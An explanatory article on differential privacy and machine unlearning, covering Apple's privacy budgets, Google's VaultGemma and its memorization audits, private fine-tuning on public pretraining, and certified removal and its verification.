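Privacy researchers increasingly and deliberately exclude inferences about groups from their definition of privacy, because the purpose of research is to learn about groups. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) accept that such inferences can harm people who were never in the data, but think that addressing this harm requires a wider ethical framework than a privacy measure can provide.

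### Apple's deployment

In June 2016 Apple announced that iOS 10 would use differential privacy to learn how large numbers of people used their phones. In its press release, Apple (2016) promised to do this "without compromising individual privacy" but did not state a privacy budget. On stage, the software chief Craig Federighi said the new features would be "meaningless if it came at the expense of your privacy", as Fortune (2016) reported. The first uses were word and emoji suggestions, search results that link into apps, and hints in the Notes app.

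Apple chose local differential privacy, in which the phone adds noise before it sends anything. This should protect people even from Apple. In the central form, an organisation collects the raw data and adds noise only to what it releases, so people have to trust the organisation.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and several academics asked Apple for the budget and got no answer. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, therefore worked it out from the software. They decompiled the code, watched it run, and changed settings to see what happened. Each piece of data had a budget of 1 or 2, which is in line with the research literature. But the software allowed several pieces a day:

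- two new words at 2 each, making 4
- ten links into apps at 1 each, making 10
- one emoji at 1
- one search hint at 1

Apple's settings allowed a total epsilon of 16 a day. Macs didn't yet send links, so their actual maximum was 6. iPhones did, but they could send only one new word a day, so their maximum was 14. Unused allowance rolled over to later days, and there was no lifetime limit, so an iPhone's total epsilon could reach 5,110 in a year. A test version of iOS 11 allowed at least 43 a day.

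The budget did not cover some information. The reports revealed which features a person used and in which language. The Mac also processed only words its owner had not typed before, so anyone with access to its database could type an unusual word and see whether the database changed. This might reveal whether the owner had typed the word before.

In September 2017 Wired asked Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, about these findings. He said that Apple had put handcuffs on itself, but that they were "made out of tissue paper", and called a budget of 14 a day "relatively pointless". He imagined a phone reporting whether its owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition. After one day at $\varepsilon=14$, the company could be about 50% sure that the owner has it, and after two days it could be almost certain. The example was simplified, because the 14 was a total over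 several kinds of data and no single health report had such a budget.

Apple replied that users had to opt in, and disputed the figures. It said the researchers had added up budgets for different kinds of data as though someone could combine them, but that it did not link emoji to health data, build profiles over time or keep IP addresses. Aleksandra Korolova, one of the researchers, answered that differential privacy is supposed to hold whatever the collector does. Apple could change its other precautions without telling anyone, and somebody else might find a way to combine the data.

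Apple's reply has some merit. Nobody can combine a phone's records from different days without knowing that they came from the same phone. Tang and colleagues left open how much this would help. But the mathematical guarantee covered only each individual record. For protection across records, users had to trust Apple's servers to discard the identifiers, and local differential privacy was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

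Apple soon published its privacy budgets in its *Differential Privacy Overview*, which was public by early November 2017, according to The Loop's *Differential Privacy paper from Apple* (2017). The overview lists a budget of 4 for most features and 2 for health data, with one or two records a day for each. If every feature has its own allowance, the total budget is 38 a day. Apple claims in the overview that it "can never associate the data it receives to any individual user", but admits in the next section that many observations from one user could in theory reveal something about that user's activity.

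In December, Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explained that the guarantee was "event-level", meaning that the unit of privacy was a single event, such as typing an emoji. In one of the methods it described, the phone encodes a word as a row of bits and, at $\varepsilon=4$, flips each bit with probability $1/(e^2+1)$, about 12%. Tang and colleagues had found the same flip probability in the code for new words, where the settings recorded the budget as 2. Budgets of 2 and 4 can describe the same noise because two words generally differ in two bits. Each differing bit can shift the odds between the words by a factor of $e^2$, so both together can shift them by $e^4$. If the encoding was already the same in 2016, the researchers' figure for new words was too low.

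Later work suggests that the concern about combining records was reasonable. Brogan's *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* describes research at Imperial College London showing how someone could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from data that Apple's scheme protects.

### Budgets in other systems

Google's RAPPOR system, which collected data from the Chrome browser, had a lifetime limit on epsilon, and Google published its code. But the limit depends on how privacy budgets are added up. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues object that Google added them up only for values that had stayed the same between reports, although different facts about one person are rarely independent.

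| System | ε | What the budget covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, macOS 10.12.3 | 6 | one day, as Tang and colleagues calculated |
| Apple, iOS 10.1.1 | 14 | one day, same source |
| Apple, emoji from 2017 | 4 | one record, with one record a day |
| Google RAPPOR | 2 | one piece of data |
| Google RAPPOR | 8 or 9 | a user's lifetime |
| 2020 US census | 19.61 | one person's record |

Large budgets are still common. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) reviewed 140 real deployments (the count comes from Tel Aviv University's *New accepted paper*). It found that budgets vary more widely in industry than in academic research, and that companies often disclose too little about them. Apple has since extended the technique to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. In the explanation quoted by MacStories, Apple describes the noise and says that hundreds of people must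 use a term before it can discover the term, but does not give a budget.

One reason people use large privacy budgets is that small ones make models much less accurate. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary classifiers label about 90% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 39.2% for one trained entirely with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=8$. In the paper that introduced the moments accountant, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86% to 73% at $\varepsilon=8$ and to 67% at $\varepsilon=2$.

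### Whether a large budget still guarantees anything

According to Francis in *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, theorists mostly regard a budget below 0.1 as very safe and one below 1 as probably acceptable. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that much larger budgets remove the attraction of a privacy guarantee, which is that nobody has to test the output for leaks afterwards. They say the noise from a small budget ruins most data releases, but a large budget leaves the guarantee "mostly void", so somebody has to test the output after all, which few projects do.

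Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, similarly warned with Kohli and Mulligan in *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019) that without meaningful implementation, differential privacy delivers "privacy mostly in name". They wanted organisations to publish their privacy budgets, and OpenDP now runs a public registry inspired by their paper.

Pilgram and colleagues asked 13 privacy experts to rate recommendations for synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones). After three rounds, the panel agreed that $\varepsilon$ is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to zero, and that such data need the same tests as any other. This is useful evidence of expert opinion, but the panel was not independent of the dispute. The organisers recruited partly through a specialist journal and conference, and Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote the paper.

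Cyffers replies that the difficulty lies in privacy itself, since no one simple number can capture the risk in every situation. Differential privacy at least lets people track the total privacy loss across releases, and later processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez favour an older alternative, k-anonymity, which blurs identifying details until each record matches at least $k-1$ others. They note that its limit of $1/k$ on the chance of identifying someone is meaningful for every value of $k$. But they concede that two overlapping releases can quickly leave a person with no protection.

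For Cyffers, a high privacy budget is informative. The first response should be to check whether the accounting is tight, and the second to look for a better algorithm. If the budget stays high, the task may require the private information. For example, an advertiser might treat each user's clicks as secret while training a model to predict them. An accurate model would then reveal what the advertiser promised to hide.

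Cyffers also thinks the choice of what to count often matters more than the exact value of $\varepsilon$. If 10,000 phones each add enough noise for a local budget of 8, the same noise gives a central budget of roughly 0.08, provided everyone trusts the server to release only the combined result. Another trick is to protect only the label in each training record, such as a diagnosis, and leave the patient's other details out of the budget. Cyffers uses Apple as an example of misleading accounting and says it advertised a budget of 1, but Tang and colleagues found that Apple had published no budget. The figure of 1 came from Apple's configuration files.

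"Void" is too strong for a budget of 8. Someone who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion still can't become more than 0.3% confident, whatever attack they use. But the same guarantee rules out almost nothing for someone who starts at 50%, and at $\varepsilon=50$ it offers no practical protection against anyone. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez also go too far when they say that every budget above zero requires testing. At 0.1, someone who starts at 50% can't become more than 52.5% confident, and no test is needed to establish this.

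Their case for testing is much stronger at the privacy budgets common in machine learning, and Cyffers values such tests too. A successful attack shows that a system leaks at least a certain amount. But a failed attack cannot restore the guarantee lost by using a large budget, and the same limit applies to tests with adversarial examples.

Cyffers's argument about accounting holds up well, since the Apple case depended on the difference between one record and a year of records. But a high budget can't serve as a signal if the company keeps it secret, as Apple did for more than a year. The two sides disagree less about advertising than they seem to, since Cyffers would accept a system with a high budget only "without claiming full privacy guarantees".

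### Choosing epsilon from an observer's odds

Hsu and colleagues found values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 7 in the research literature, often with no explanation. They proposed choosing $\varepsilon$ by what taking part might cost people. If someone who stays out of a study expects to lose \$10 from privacy harms, joining adds at most $(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\times\$10$ to that expected loss. This is about \$1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and \$17 at $\varepsilon=1$, and the study should pay the participant at least that much.

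Pathiraja and Reiter start from the observer's odds instead. They compare the odds that a person has some sensitive trait if that person is in the data with the odds if they are not. The agency releasing the data decides the largest factor, $B$, by which the release may increase the ratio between the two. Because the release can increase it by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, the budget follows:

$$\varepsilon=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln B$$

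The agency can set a different $B$ for observers with different prior beliefs and use the smallest resulting budget. In the example, it allows a tenfold increase for some observers but only a doubling for one who initially thinks that being in the data makes no difference to the odds. The doubling is the strictest limit and gives a budget of about 0.35. By the same calculation, a budget of 8 would suit an agency that tolerates an almost nine-million-fold increase.

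They apply this to a study of Crohn's disease with 1,095 participants, about half of whom had the disease, compared with roughly one in 800 people in the population. Anyone who learns that a neighbour took part can already raise their estimate of the chance that the neighbour has the disease from one in 800 to one in two. No choice of $\varepsilon$ changes that, because it follows from the study's design, not the released statistics.

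The method still leaves the agency to decide how much risk is tolerable. Judson and Feigenbaum warned that a Greek letter can hide this kind of social choice. The method also assumes that one person's data does not change what the observer believes about everyone else, which may be false in a small or closely connected group. It covers only the case where $\delta$ is zero, whereas most machine learning with differential privacy uses a positive $\delta$.

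## VaultGemma and the unit of privacy

Apple's budget of 4 covered one typed emoji, while the census budget of 19.61 covered everything in one person's record. A budget means little unless we know what counts as one record, which researchers call the unit of privacy. Choosing a unit is especially hard when training a language model, because text from the web is not divided into records with one owner each.

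In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, which it described as the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The model has one billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Its guarantee is $\varepsilon\le 2.0$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words, so a sequence is roughly 750 English words.

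### Clipping, noise and very large batches

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. For each sequence, the training software computes a gradient, a list of small adjustments that would have made the correct tokens more likely. In ordinary training an unusual sequence can produce a very large gradient, and the model may end up memorising it. The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, its technical report, describes how Google limited this with a method called DP-SGD:

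1. Draw a random batch. Every sequence has the same small chance of inclusion, and a batch holds about 518,000 of them on average.
2. Clip the gradients. Compute a separate gradient for each sequence, and scale down any that is longer than a fixed limit $C$.
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients and add a random number to every entry in the total, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about $0.61\,C$.
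4. Adjust the model, and repeat 100,000 times.

After clipping, one sequence can shift the total by at most $C$. The noise only partly hides a shift of that size, but an observer also doesn't know which batches contained the sequence. Accounting software combines both effects over all training steps to calculate the final privacy budget.

The noise added at each training step doesn't grow with the number of sequences in the batch, so using a huge batch reduces its effect. Huge batches take a lot of computing, and the model still performs worse. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while a Gemma 3 model of the same size, trained without differential privacy, answered 40%. Google considers VaultGemma about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

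### From one sequence to one person

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2. Its software cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so a sequence corresponds to neither a document nor a person. It also sampled some documents repeatedly, up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. Under the guarantee, each copy of a repeated sequence is a separate record.

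A fact that occurs in only one sequence gets strong protection. The guarantee compares the real model with one trained after blanking that sequence. Ignoring the tiny $\delta$, someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sequence was in the data can't use the model to raise that estimate above about 7.4 in a million. For someone trying to work out which of two phone numbers the sequence contained, $\varepsilon$ doubles to 4, for the reason Pathiraja and Reiter gave.

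The same reasoning covers a person whose data fill $k$ sequences. Let $P_j$ be the probability of some output after blanking $j$ of them. Applying the guarantee once for each sequence gives

$$P_0\le e^{\varepsilon}P_1+\delta\le e^{2\varepsilon}P_2+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta\le\dots\le e^{k\varepsilon}P_k+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

The budget is multiplied by $k$, and $\delta$ grows exponentially.

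| Sequences containing the person's data | ε | δ | A one-in-a-million suspicion can rise to (ignoring δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 | 99.8% |
| 13 | 26 | more than 1 | no limit |

If only one web page mentions a person but Google sampled that page seven times, the fourth row applies to that person. At ten sequences, $\delta$ allows almost a 1% chance of an outcome that the budget would otherwise rule out. At 13 sequences, the formula provides no guarantee, and someone who has posted on a forum for years has probably filled far more than 13.

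This formula works for any differentially private procedure, but more exact accounting exists for DP-SGD. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, calculates the guarantee for a group directly, by tracking how many of its $k$ records are likely to land in the same batch. In one of Ganesh's examples, the general approach failed numerically, and a standard software library returned an infinite $\varepsilon$ for groups of nine or more. The direct method might give VaultGemma a much smaller $\delta$ for groups, but it would not bring $\varepsilon$ back down to 2, because Ganesh treats $k$ times the single-record $\varepsilon$ as a lower limit on the group's $\varepsilon$ when $\delta$ is held fixed.

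A weak guarantee does not mean that the model leaks. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers, some of them 50 times, in the data they used to fine-tune (further train) four small models, including VaultGemma. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret to see whether it would produce the secret. When they fine-tuned with differential privacy at $\varepsilon=5$ for each example, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, even though the group formula gives a worthless $\varepsilon$ of 250 for a secret repeated 50 times. They caution that stronger attacks might succeed. The protection also reduced VaultGemma's accuracy on a test with three possible answers from 54% to 32%, about what guessing would achieve.

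### Why Google did not protect whole people

Protecting each person would require knowing whose data are in each sequence. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making artificial data with differential privacy, every example would need a stable label for each real person connected with it, and such labels are essentially never available. An email, for instance, may contain the secrets of its sender, its recipients and people it mentions. Protecting all of a sender's emails would still leave copies of the sender's secrets unprotected in other people's messages.

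Other units have their own problems. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) points out that hiding a single word rarely hides the private information around it, while protecting an entire conversation requires so much noise that the result may be useless.

Person-level protection is more practical when a company's data are linked to user accounts. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025), two Google researchers limited how many examples each user could contribute. They then either added enough noise to cover that many examples or built batches by drawing users instead of examples. They proved that the first approach needs far less noise than earlier calculations suggested. On two text datasets, both approaches improved a 350-million-parameter model despite the stricter guarantee.

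Google's choice of the sequence as the unit of privacy was therefore reasonable for web text. But anyone who repeats the privacy budget of 2 without saying that it applies per sequence will make the guarantee sound as though it protects people.

### Where the unit disappears

The privacy section of the technical report defines the unit of privacy as a sequence of 1,024 tokens "after sampling and packing", and explains that repeated sequences count separately. In the introduction, the VaultGemma Team writes more loosely that private pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) lets a model learn without being "overly influenced by any single document or user's data". The guarantee does not establish this, because a document can fill many sequences and a user can write many documents.

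Sinha and McKenna (2025) are more careful in the research blog post that announced the model, also titled *VaultGemma*. They explain what a sequence is and recommend user-level privacy where data clearly belong to particular users. They also explain the practical consequence, which readers need to know to avoid overreading the budget. If a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to provide it.

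Google's other pages do not explain the unit of privacy. The model card, Google's description of VaultGemma on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and calls the model private "with respect to the individual examples in the training set". It does not define "example" in this context, so a reader could easily take the word to mean a whole document. The product page, Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma*, uses the term "sequence-level" but does not explain it. It also advertises that VaultGemma "Helps ensure privacy compliance" and can be used to train custom models that are "private by design".

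The last phrase also changes which system the claim covers. A custom model learns from new data, which the pretraining guarantee does not protect. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, they recovered 6.3% of the secrets repeated 20 times and 45.8% of those repeated 50 times. The guarantee for the original training data still held. The model card makes this distinction correctly, recommending the model for fine-tuning on sensitive data when the base model itself must not carry risks from its pretraining data.

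In the press, the unit was missing from headlines and opening sentences:

- SiliconANGLE's *Google's VaultGemma sets new standards for privacy-preserving AI performance* (2025) described algorithms that "prevent sensitive data from being leaked".
- Help Net Security's *Google introduces VaultGemma, a differentially private LLM built for secure data handling* called the model safer for "handling confidential information" in healthcare, finance and government. This sounds like protection for what users give the model, which private training does not provide.
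- ITdaily's *LLM that Stays Silent when Necessary* claimed in its headline that VaultGemma "Intentionally Forgets Sensitive Data". In fact the training method treats a phone number and a recipe alike. The article's first sentence was more accurate, and said only that the model is much less likely to repeat sensitive training data word for word.

*Masking Private Data in Training Sets*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, is careful overall but starts misleadingly. Its subtitle describes VaultGemma as "redacting personal information", although differential privacy redacts nothing, and its first paragraph describes a model "guaranteed not to remember such facts" as a person's name or address. Later, the article gives the 1,024-token unit and warns that the model can learn a celebrity's leaked address if several publications printed it. This warning slightly understates the protection by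 limiting it to unique examples, since a fact that appears in two sequences still has a privacy budget of 4.

Before journalists left out the unit of privacy, Google's technical report had already extended it to documents and users, and two of Google's pages had omitted its definition.

### Two tests of memorization

Google also tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training text. The team sampled about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50. No continuation matched the original exactly or differed from it by 10% or less. The blog and the model card present this as evidence that the training method worked.

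Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a very different result from a similar test in their 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. VaultGemma exactly reproduced 7.6% of their passages and came within 10% of an exact match on 12.6%. With five attempts at each passage, exact copies rose to 9.8%.

The main difference was the choice of passages. Google sampled across its training data, where most passages probably occur only once or a few times. Diwan and colleagues used a benchmark of 15,000 passages, of which 14,460 survived their checks. Each of these had appeared at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text, and each opening had only one continuation there. They also excluded passages that repeated themselves. Google has not released VaultGemma's training data, so outsiders cannot check how often these passages appeared in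 it. They can only infer that the passages were common there, because text that is common in one large web collection is likely to be common in another.

Even for an ordinary model, the amount of copying depends heavily on which passages are tested. Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, which Google trained without differential privacy, reproduced 0.04% of the passages in Google's test, according to *Masking Private Data in Training Sets*. It reproduced 10.9% of those chosen by Diwan and colleagues. On rare text, Gemma 2 copied very little and VaultGemma copied nothing that Google could detect. On frequently repeated text, VaultGemma copied about 30% less than Gemma 2, but some of that difference may be due to VaultGemma's smaller size, since larger models usually memorize more.

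This pattern is to be expected from the guarantee. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that a fact must recur several times before a privately trained model learns it. If such a model could not learn from repetition, it could not learn grammar or the capital of France.

Nothing in the workshop paper contradicts the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues make clear. In their most striking example, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half exactly. Guessing 20 such characters is practically impossible, so the hash was almost certainly in the training data. Under the guarantee, if only five sequences had contained the hash, the probability of this success would have been at most about four in ten million. Even with 14,460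 passages to choose from, such an example would be very unlikely. More than five sequences therefore probably contained the hash, unless Google's software departed from the proof.

To challenge the guarantee itself, someone would have to show that VaultGemma reproduces random strings that occur in only one training sequence. Google could test this directly by planting such strings before training. Its test of a million ordinary passages was also relevant but could not show how the model handles text that occurs many times. The workshop result does refute the broader claim that VaultGemma does not memorize its training text.

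The evidence about personal information is much weaker. Diwan and colleagues sent VaultGemma 200 queries such as "Email address of Alice is" and matched two of the answers to real people. In one case they confirmed a council employee's name and employer and found that the email address existed, but they verified only the country code of the phone number. Their appendix lists six templates and ten first names, which make 60 different prompts. They also used a setting that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the reported 1% rate rests on very few independent attempts. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the details came from the training data and that the matches are not calibrated evidence of memorization.

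### Private fine-tuning on public data

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start, partly in response to a more common practice. A company takes a model pretrained on web text without privacy protection, fine-tunes it with differential privacy on its own sensitive data, and calls the result private. The privacy budget then covers only the fine-tuning data.

Pretraining on public data can make private models much more accurate. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, report that an ImageNet classifier pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% accuracy at $\varepsilon=1$, compared with about 39% for private training from scratch at $\varepsilon=8$. In some such experiments the labels "public" and "private" were almost backwards, because any researcher could download ImageNet,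 the supposedly private data, while the public images came from a collection that Google had never released.

Their central example concerns a real person, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 had memorized from a web document. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with a very strict privacy budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and promises that the model preserves privacy. Peter types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company's guarantee still holds, because it covers only the customers' messages and Peter's number was in the pretraining data, but Peter would probably still object that the model had revealed his number.

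Tramèr and colleagues argue, on explicitly moral grounds, that a model can do harm by repeating the number even though it was already public and someone else had posted it. People often share information for a particular purpose, or do not know that it is online at all. GPT-2, for example, also learned from a private chat that somebody had posted, probably without the participants' knowledge. A model can spread such details far beyond the page where they appeared. Similarly, someone who gathers a stranger's scattered details and publishes them together does harm even if each one was already available.

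Tramèr and colleagues doubt that companies can solve the problem by explaining the guarantee better, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data. They worry that a leak from a supposedly private model would also damage trust in uses such as the census, where the protection does cover everyone's records. They do not measure public trust, but their criticism of the label does not depend on such measurements. AIhub's *Considerations for differentially private learning with large-scale public pretraining* (2024) reported that their paper won a best paper award in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

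One proposal is to pretrain only on carefully chosen text, such as Wikipedia, or on data whose owners have agreed to this use. VaultGemma instead extends the privacy guarantee to the pretraining data, though only for one sequence at a time. Neither approach protects what people type into a finished model. The most accurate privately fine-tuned models are often too large to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their messages to a company's servers, and the privacy budget does not cover those messages.

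## Unlearning and the verification that data are gone

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from one record, and a developer has to arrange it before training. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of some of the training data from a model that has already been trained, perhaps because a patient has withdrawn consent for a scan or a company has found pirated books in its collection. Deleting the data from storage does not change the model, because training has already fitted its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to that data.

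Researchers use the word "unlearning" for three different things:

- Retraining without the data. The developer deletes the records and trains again. To save time, some developers split the training set into parts and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one of them.
- Approximate removal with a certificate. The developer adjusts the existing model, and a proof shows that the result is statistically close to what retraining would have produced.
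- Suppressing a topic or ability. The developer edits a model so that it no longer draws a certain celebrity or explains how to make a poison. Concept erasure, which removes an attribute from a model's internal representations, is a related technique with guarantees of its own.

Removing data can happen without suppressing a topic, and the reverse is also true. A language model retrained without the Harry Potter books would still contain a good deal of information about Harry Potter from reviews and fan fiction. An image generator that no longer draws a celebrity may still be influenced by every photograph of that person in its training data.

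### The definition of certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the standard definition. Let $A$ be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let $M$ be a procedure that removes a record $x$ from a model trained on the dataset $D$. The procedure performs $\varepsilon$-certified removal if, for every dataset $D$, every record $x$ in it and every set $T$ of possible models,

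$$e^{-\varepsilon}\le\frac{\Pr[M(A(D),D,x)\in T]}{\Pr[A(D\setminus x)\in T]}\le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Differential privacy uses the same measure of closeness, but here it compares a model after removal with one that was never trained on the record. A looser version adds the allowance $\delta$.

The probabilities come from random choices during training and removal, so the certificate applies to the procedure and not to any particular set of weights. Nobody can tell whether it holds by inspecting a finished model.

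Guo and colleagues also explain why getting the weights close to those of a retrained model is not enough. In their example, a simple model has one weight for each training record, and a weight is zero if its record was absent. A removal method that shrinks a deleted record's weight to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.001 knows that the record was in the training data.

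Their own method covers linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. It requires a convex loss function. The loss measures a model's errors during training, and with a standard penalty on large weights, a convex loss has the shape of a bowl with one lowest point. Training finds that point, $w^*$. Taking away a record moves it slightly, and a single calculation estimates where it has gone:

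$$w^-=w^*+H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the removed record's contribution to the slope of the loss, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The estimate is usually slightly off, and the error could reveal something about the record. To hide it, the developer adds a random linear term to the loss during the original training, and so has to prepare for removals before training the model. The errors also add up over successive removals, and the developer must retrain once they reach a limit.

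This works well where it applies. On a million photographs of scenes, Guo and colleagues could support more than 10,000 removals if they accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. One removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining. However, the certificate covered only the linear classifier. It did not cover removing pictures from the large network underneath, which was trained on a billion Instagram images that they treated as public.

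A model trained with differential privacy also satisfies the definition without any removal, because it hardly depended on the record in the first place. Google could leave VaultGemma unchanged and certify the removal of any one training sequence at $\varepsilon=2$. The certification would be valid, but someone notified of a "certified removal" would probably expect the company to have done something.

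### From convex losses to neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex. It has many low points, and two training runs on identical data can end at different ones, so the calculation above has no single target. Guo and colleagues stated that their method did not support such losses. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, warn that certificates based on this kind of estimate can be inaccurate for non-convex models.

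Researchers have found this assumption hard to drop. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) still relies on it, and says the main remaining challenge is determining whether the paper's assumptions hold for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Earlier methods for non-convex losses usually required other quantities that nobody can calculate for a large network, such as how fast the slope of the loss can change.

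Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, removed these conditions. Their method makes no assumption about the loss:

1. Scale down the model's weights if their overall length exceeds a limit.
2. Train further on the retained data only. At each step, clip the gradient and add random noise to every weight.
3. Once the noise has blurred the difference between a model that saw the deleted data and one that did not, continue with ordinary training to recover accuracy.

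The proof compares the result with a model that was trained without the deleted data and then put through the same noisy steps, so "close to retraining" means close to retraining plus noise.

The noise is severe. In one experiment, the method limited the weight vector of a 20,000-weight network to a length of 20. Each step halved the existing weights and added noise with a typical length of about 35. After 30 steps the network's accuracy was almost zero, though it then recovered faster than a network trained from scratch. The method needed 23 passes through the data to reach 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 30 for retraining.

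VaultGemma has 50,000 times as many weights as that network. With the same noise on each weight, the full noise vector would be more than 220 times as long. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that very large models are a problem for their method. In their biggest experiment, they froze a pretrained image network, again treated as public, and removed data only from three new layers on top. The method reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

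Later work tries to reduce the damage. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adds noise to one block of weights at a time and still needs no convexity. A 2026 overview, *SoK*, nevertheless describes overcoming non-convexity as a way to make certified unlearning possible for large deep models. A certificate without assumptions about the loss now exists, but only networks that are tiny by the standards of commercial AI have received one in full.

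### Can weights show that data are gone?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic difficulty in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each step uses only the average of the adjustments computed for the examples in a batch. Different batches can have the same average adjustment, just as 2 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 5, so different data can produce the same step, the same series of steps and the same final weights.

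The proof shows that with large enough batches from the same source, such coincidences exist to any desired precision. In experiments on a small network for handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 images that left out a chosen image could reproduce a training step with an error of about one millionth.

Another definition counts data as "unlearned" if training without them could have produced the model's weights. The original model may already meet this definition, so a company could correctly call the data unlearned without changing anything. A log of the training steps doesn't prove whether the data were used, because the same log may fit training with or without them. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an outsider could audit only a company's claim to have run a particular algorithm.

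Thudi and colleagues' result does not invalidate certified removal, although they say it "invalidates all existing approximate approaches to unlearning". Suppose a company responds to every deletion request by leaving its model unchanged. The definition of certified removal compares that model with one produced by an algorithm that uses only the retained data. The algorithm's output is the same whether the deleted record was Alice's or Bob's. The unchanged model has to resemble this output in both cases, which is possible only if training was insensitive to the record from the start. A coincidental match between two particular datasets is not enough, because the definition covers all datasets. Thudi and colleagues credit certified methods with rigorous guarantees and ask only for a further check that the company ran the certified algorithm.

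Their evidence is also narrower than their conclusion. They reproduced individual training steps of a small network, not a complete training run, and their proof allows someone to keep enlarging the dataset and the batches. They admit they don't know what the datasets in their proof look like. Other data could plausibly substitute for an ordinary handwritten 3, but much less plausibly for an unusual record, such as the random-looking hash that VaultGemma completed. A model's behaviour can therefore be strong evidence that it still retains data.

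The argument is much stronger for absence. If a model fails to complete such a hash, it may have lost the hash or may need a different prompt, and no one can tell from the weights which algorithm produced them. Someone who has asked for deletion therefore needs both a proof about the algorithm and evidence that the company ran it on the model now in use. Thudi and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that a computer performed a stated calculation, but note that this would also require controls on where the remaining data came from.

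### What the existing checks measure

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, divides the methods into behavioural and parametric ones. A behavioural check looks at a model's answers. It might measure accuracy on the deleted examples, or use membership inference, which guesses from the model's confidence whether an example was in the training data. A parametric check examines the weights, or quantities calculated from them such as gradients. The two kinds of evidence can disagree, and the survey cites work in which a model passed one criterion for unlearning and failed another.

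Behavioural tests of unlearning are easy to misread. A network that has forgotten some photographs of cats should still recognise the cats in them about as well as it recognises cats in new photographs. If it gets all of them wrong, it is behaving differently from a model retrained without those photographs, and the difference may reveal which photographs were removed.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test the algorithm instead of one finished model. Their auditor plays a guessing game many times:

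1. Divide a pool of images into batches and pick half of the batches at random.
2. Train a network on those batches and the retained images, then run the unlearning algorithm on the batches.
3. From the resulting network's answers, guess which batches it learned and then unlearned, and which it never saw.

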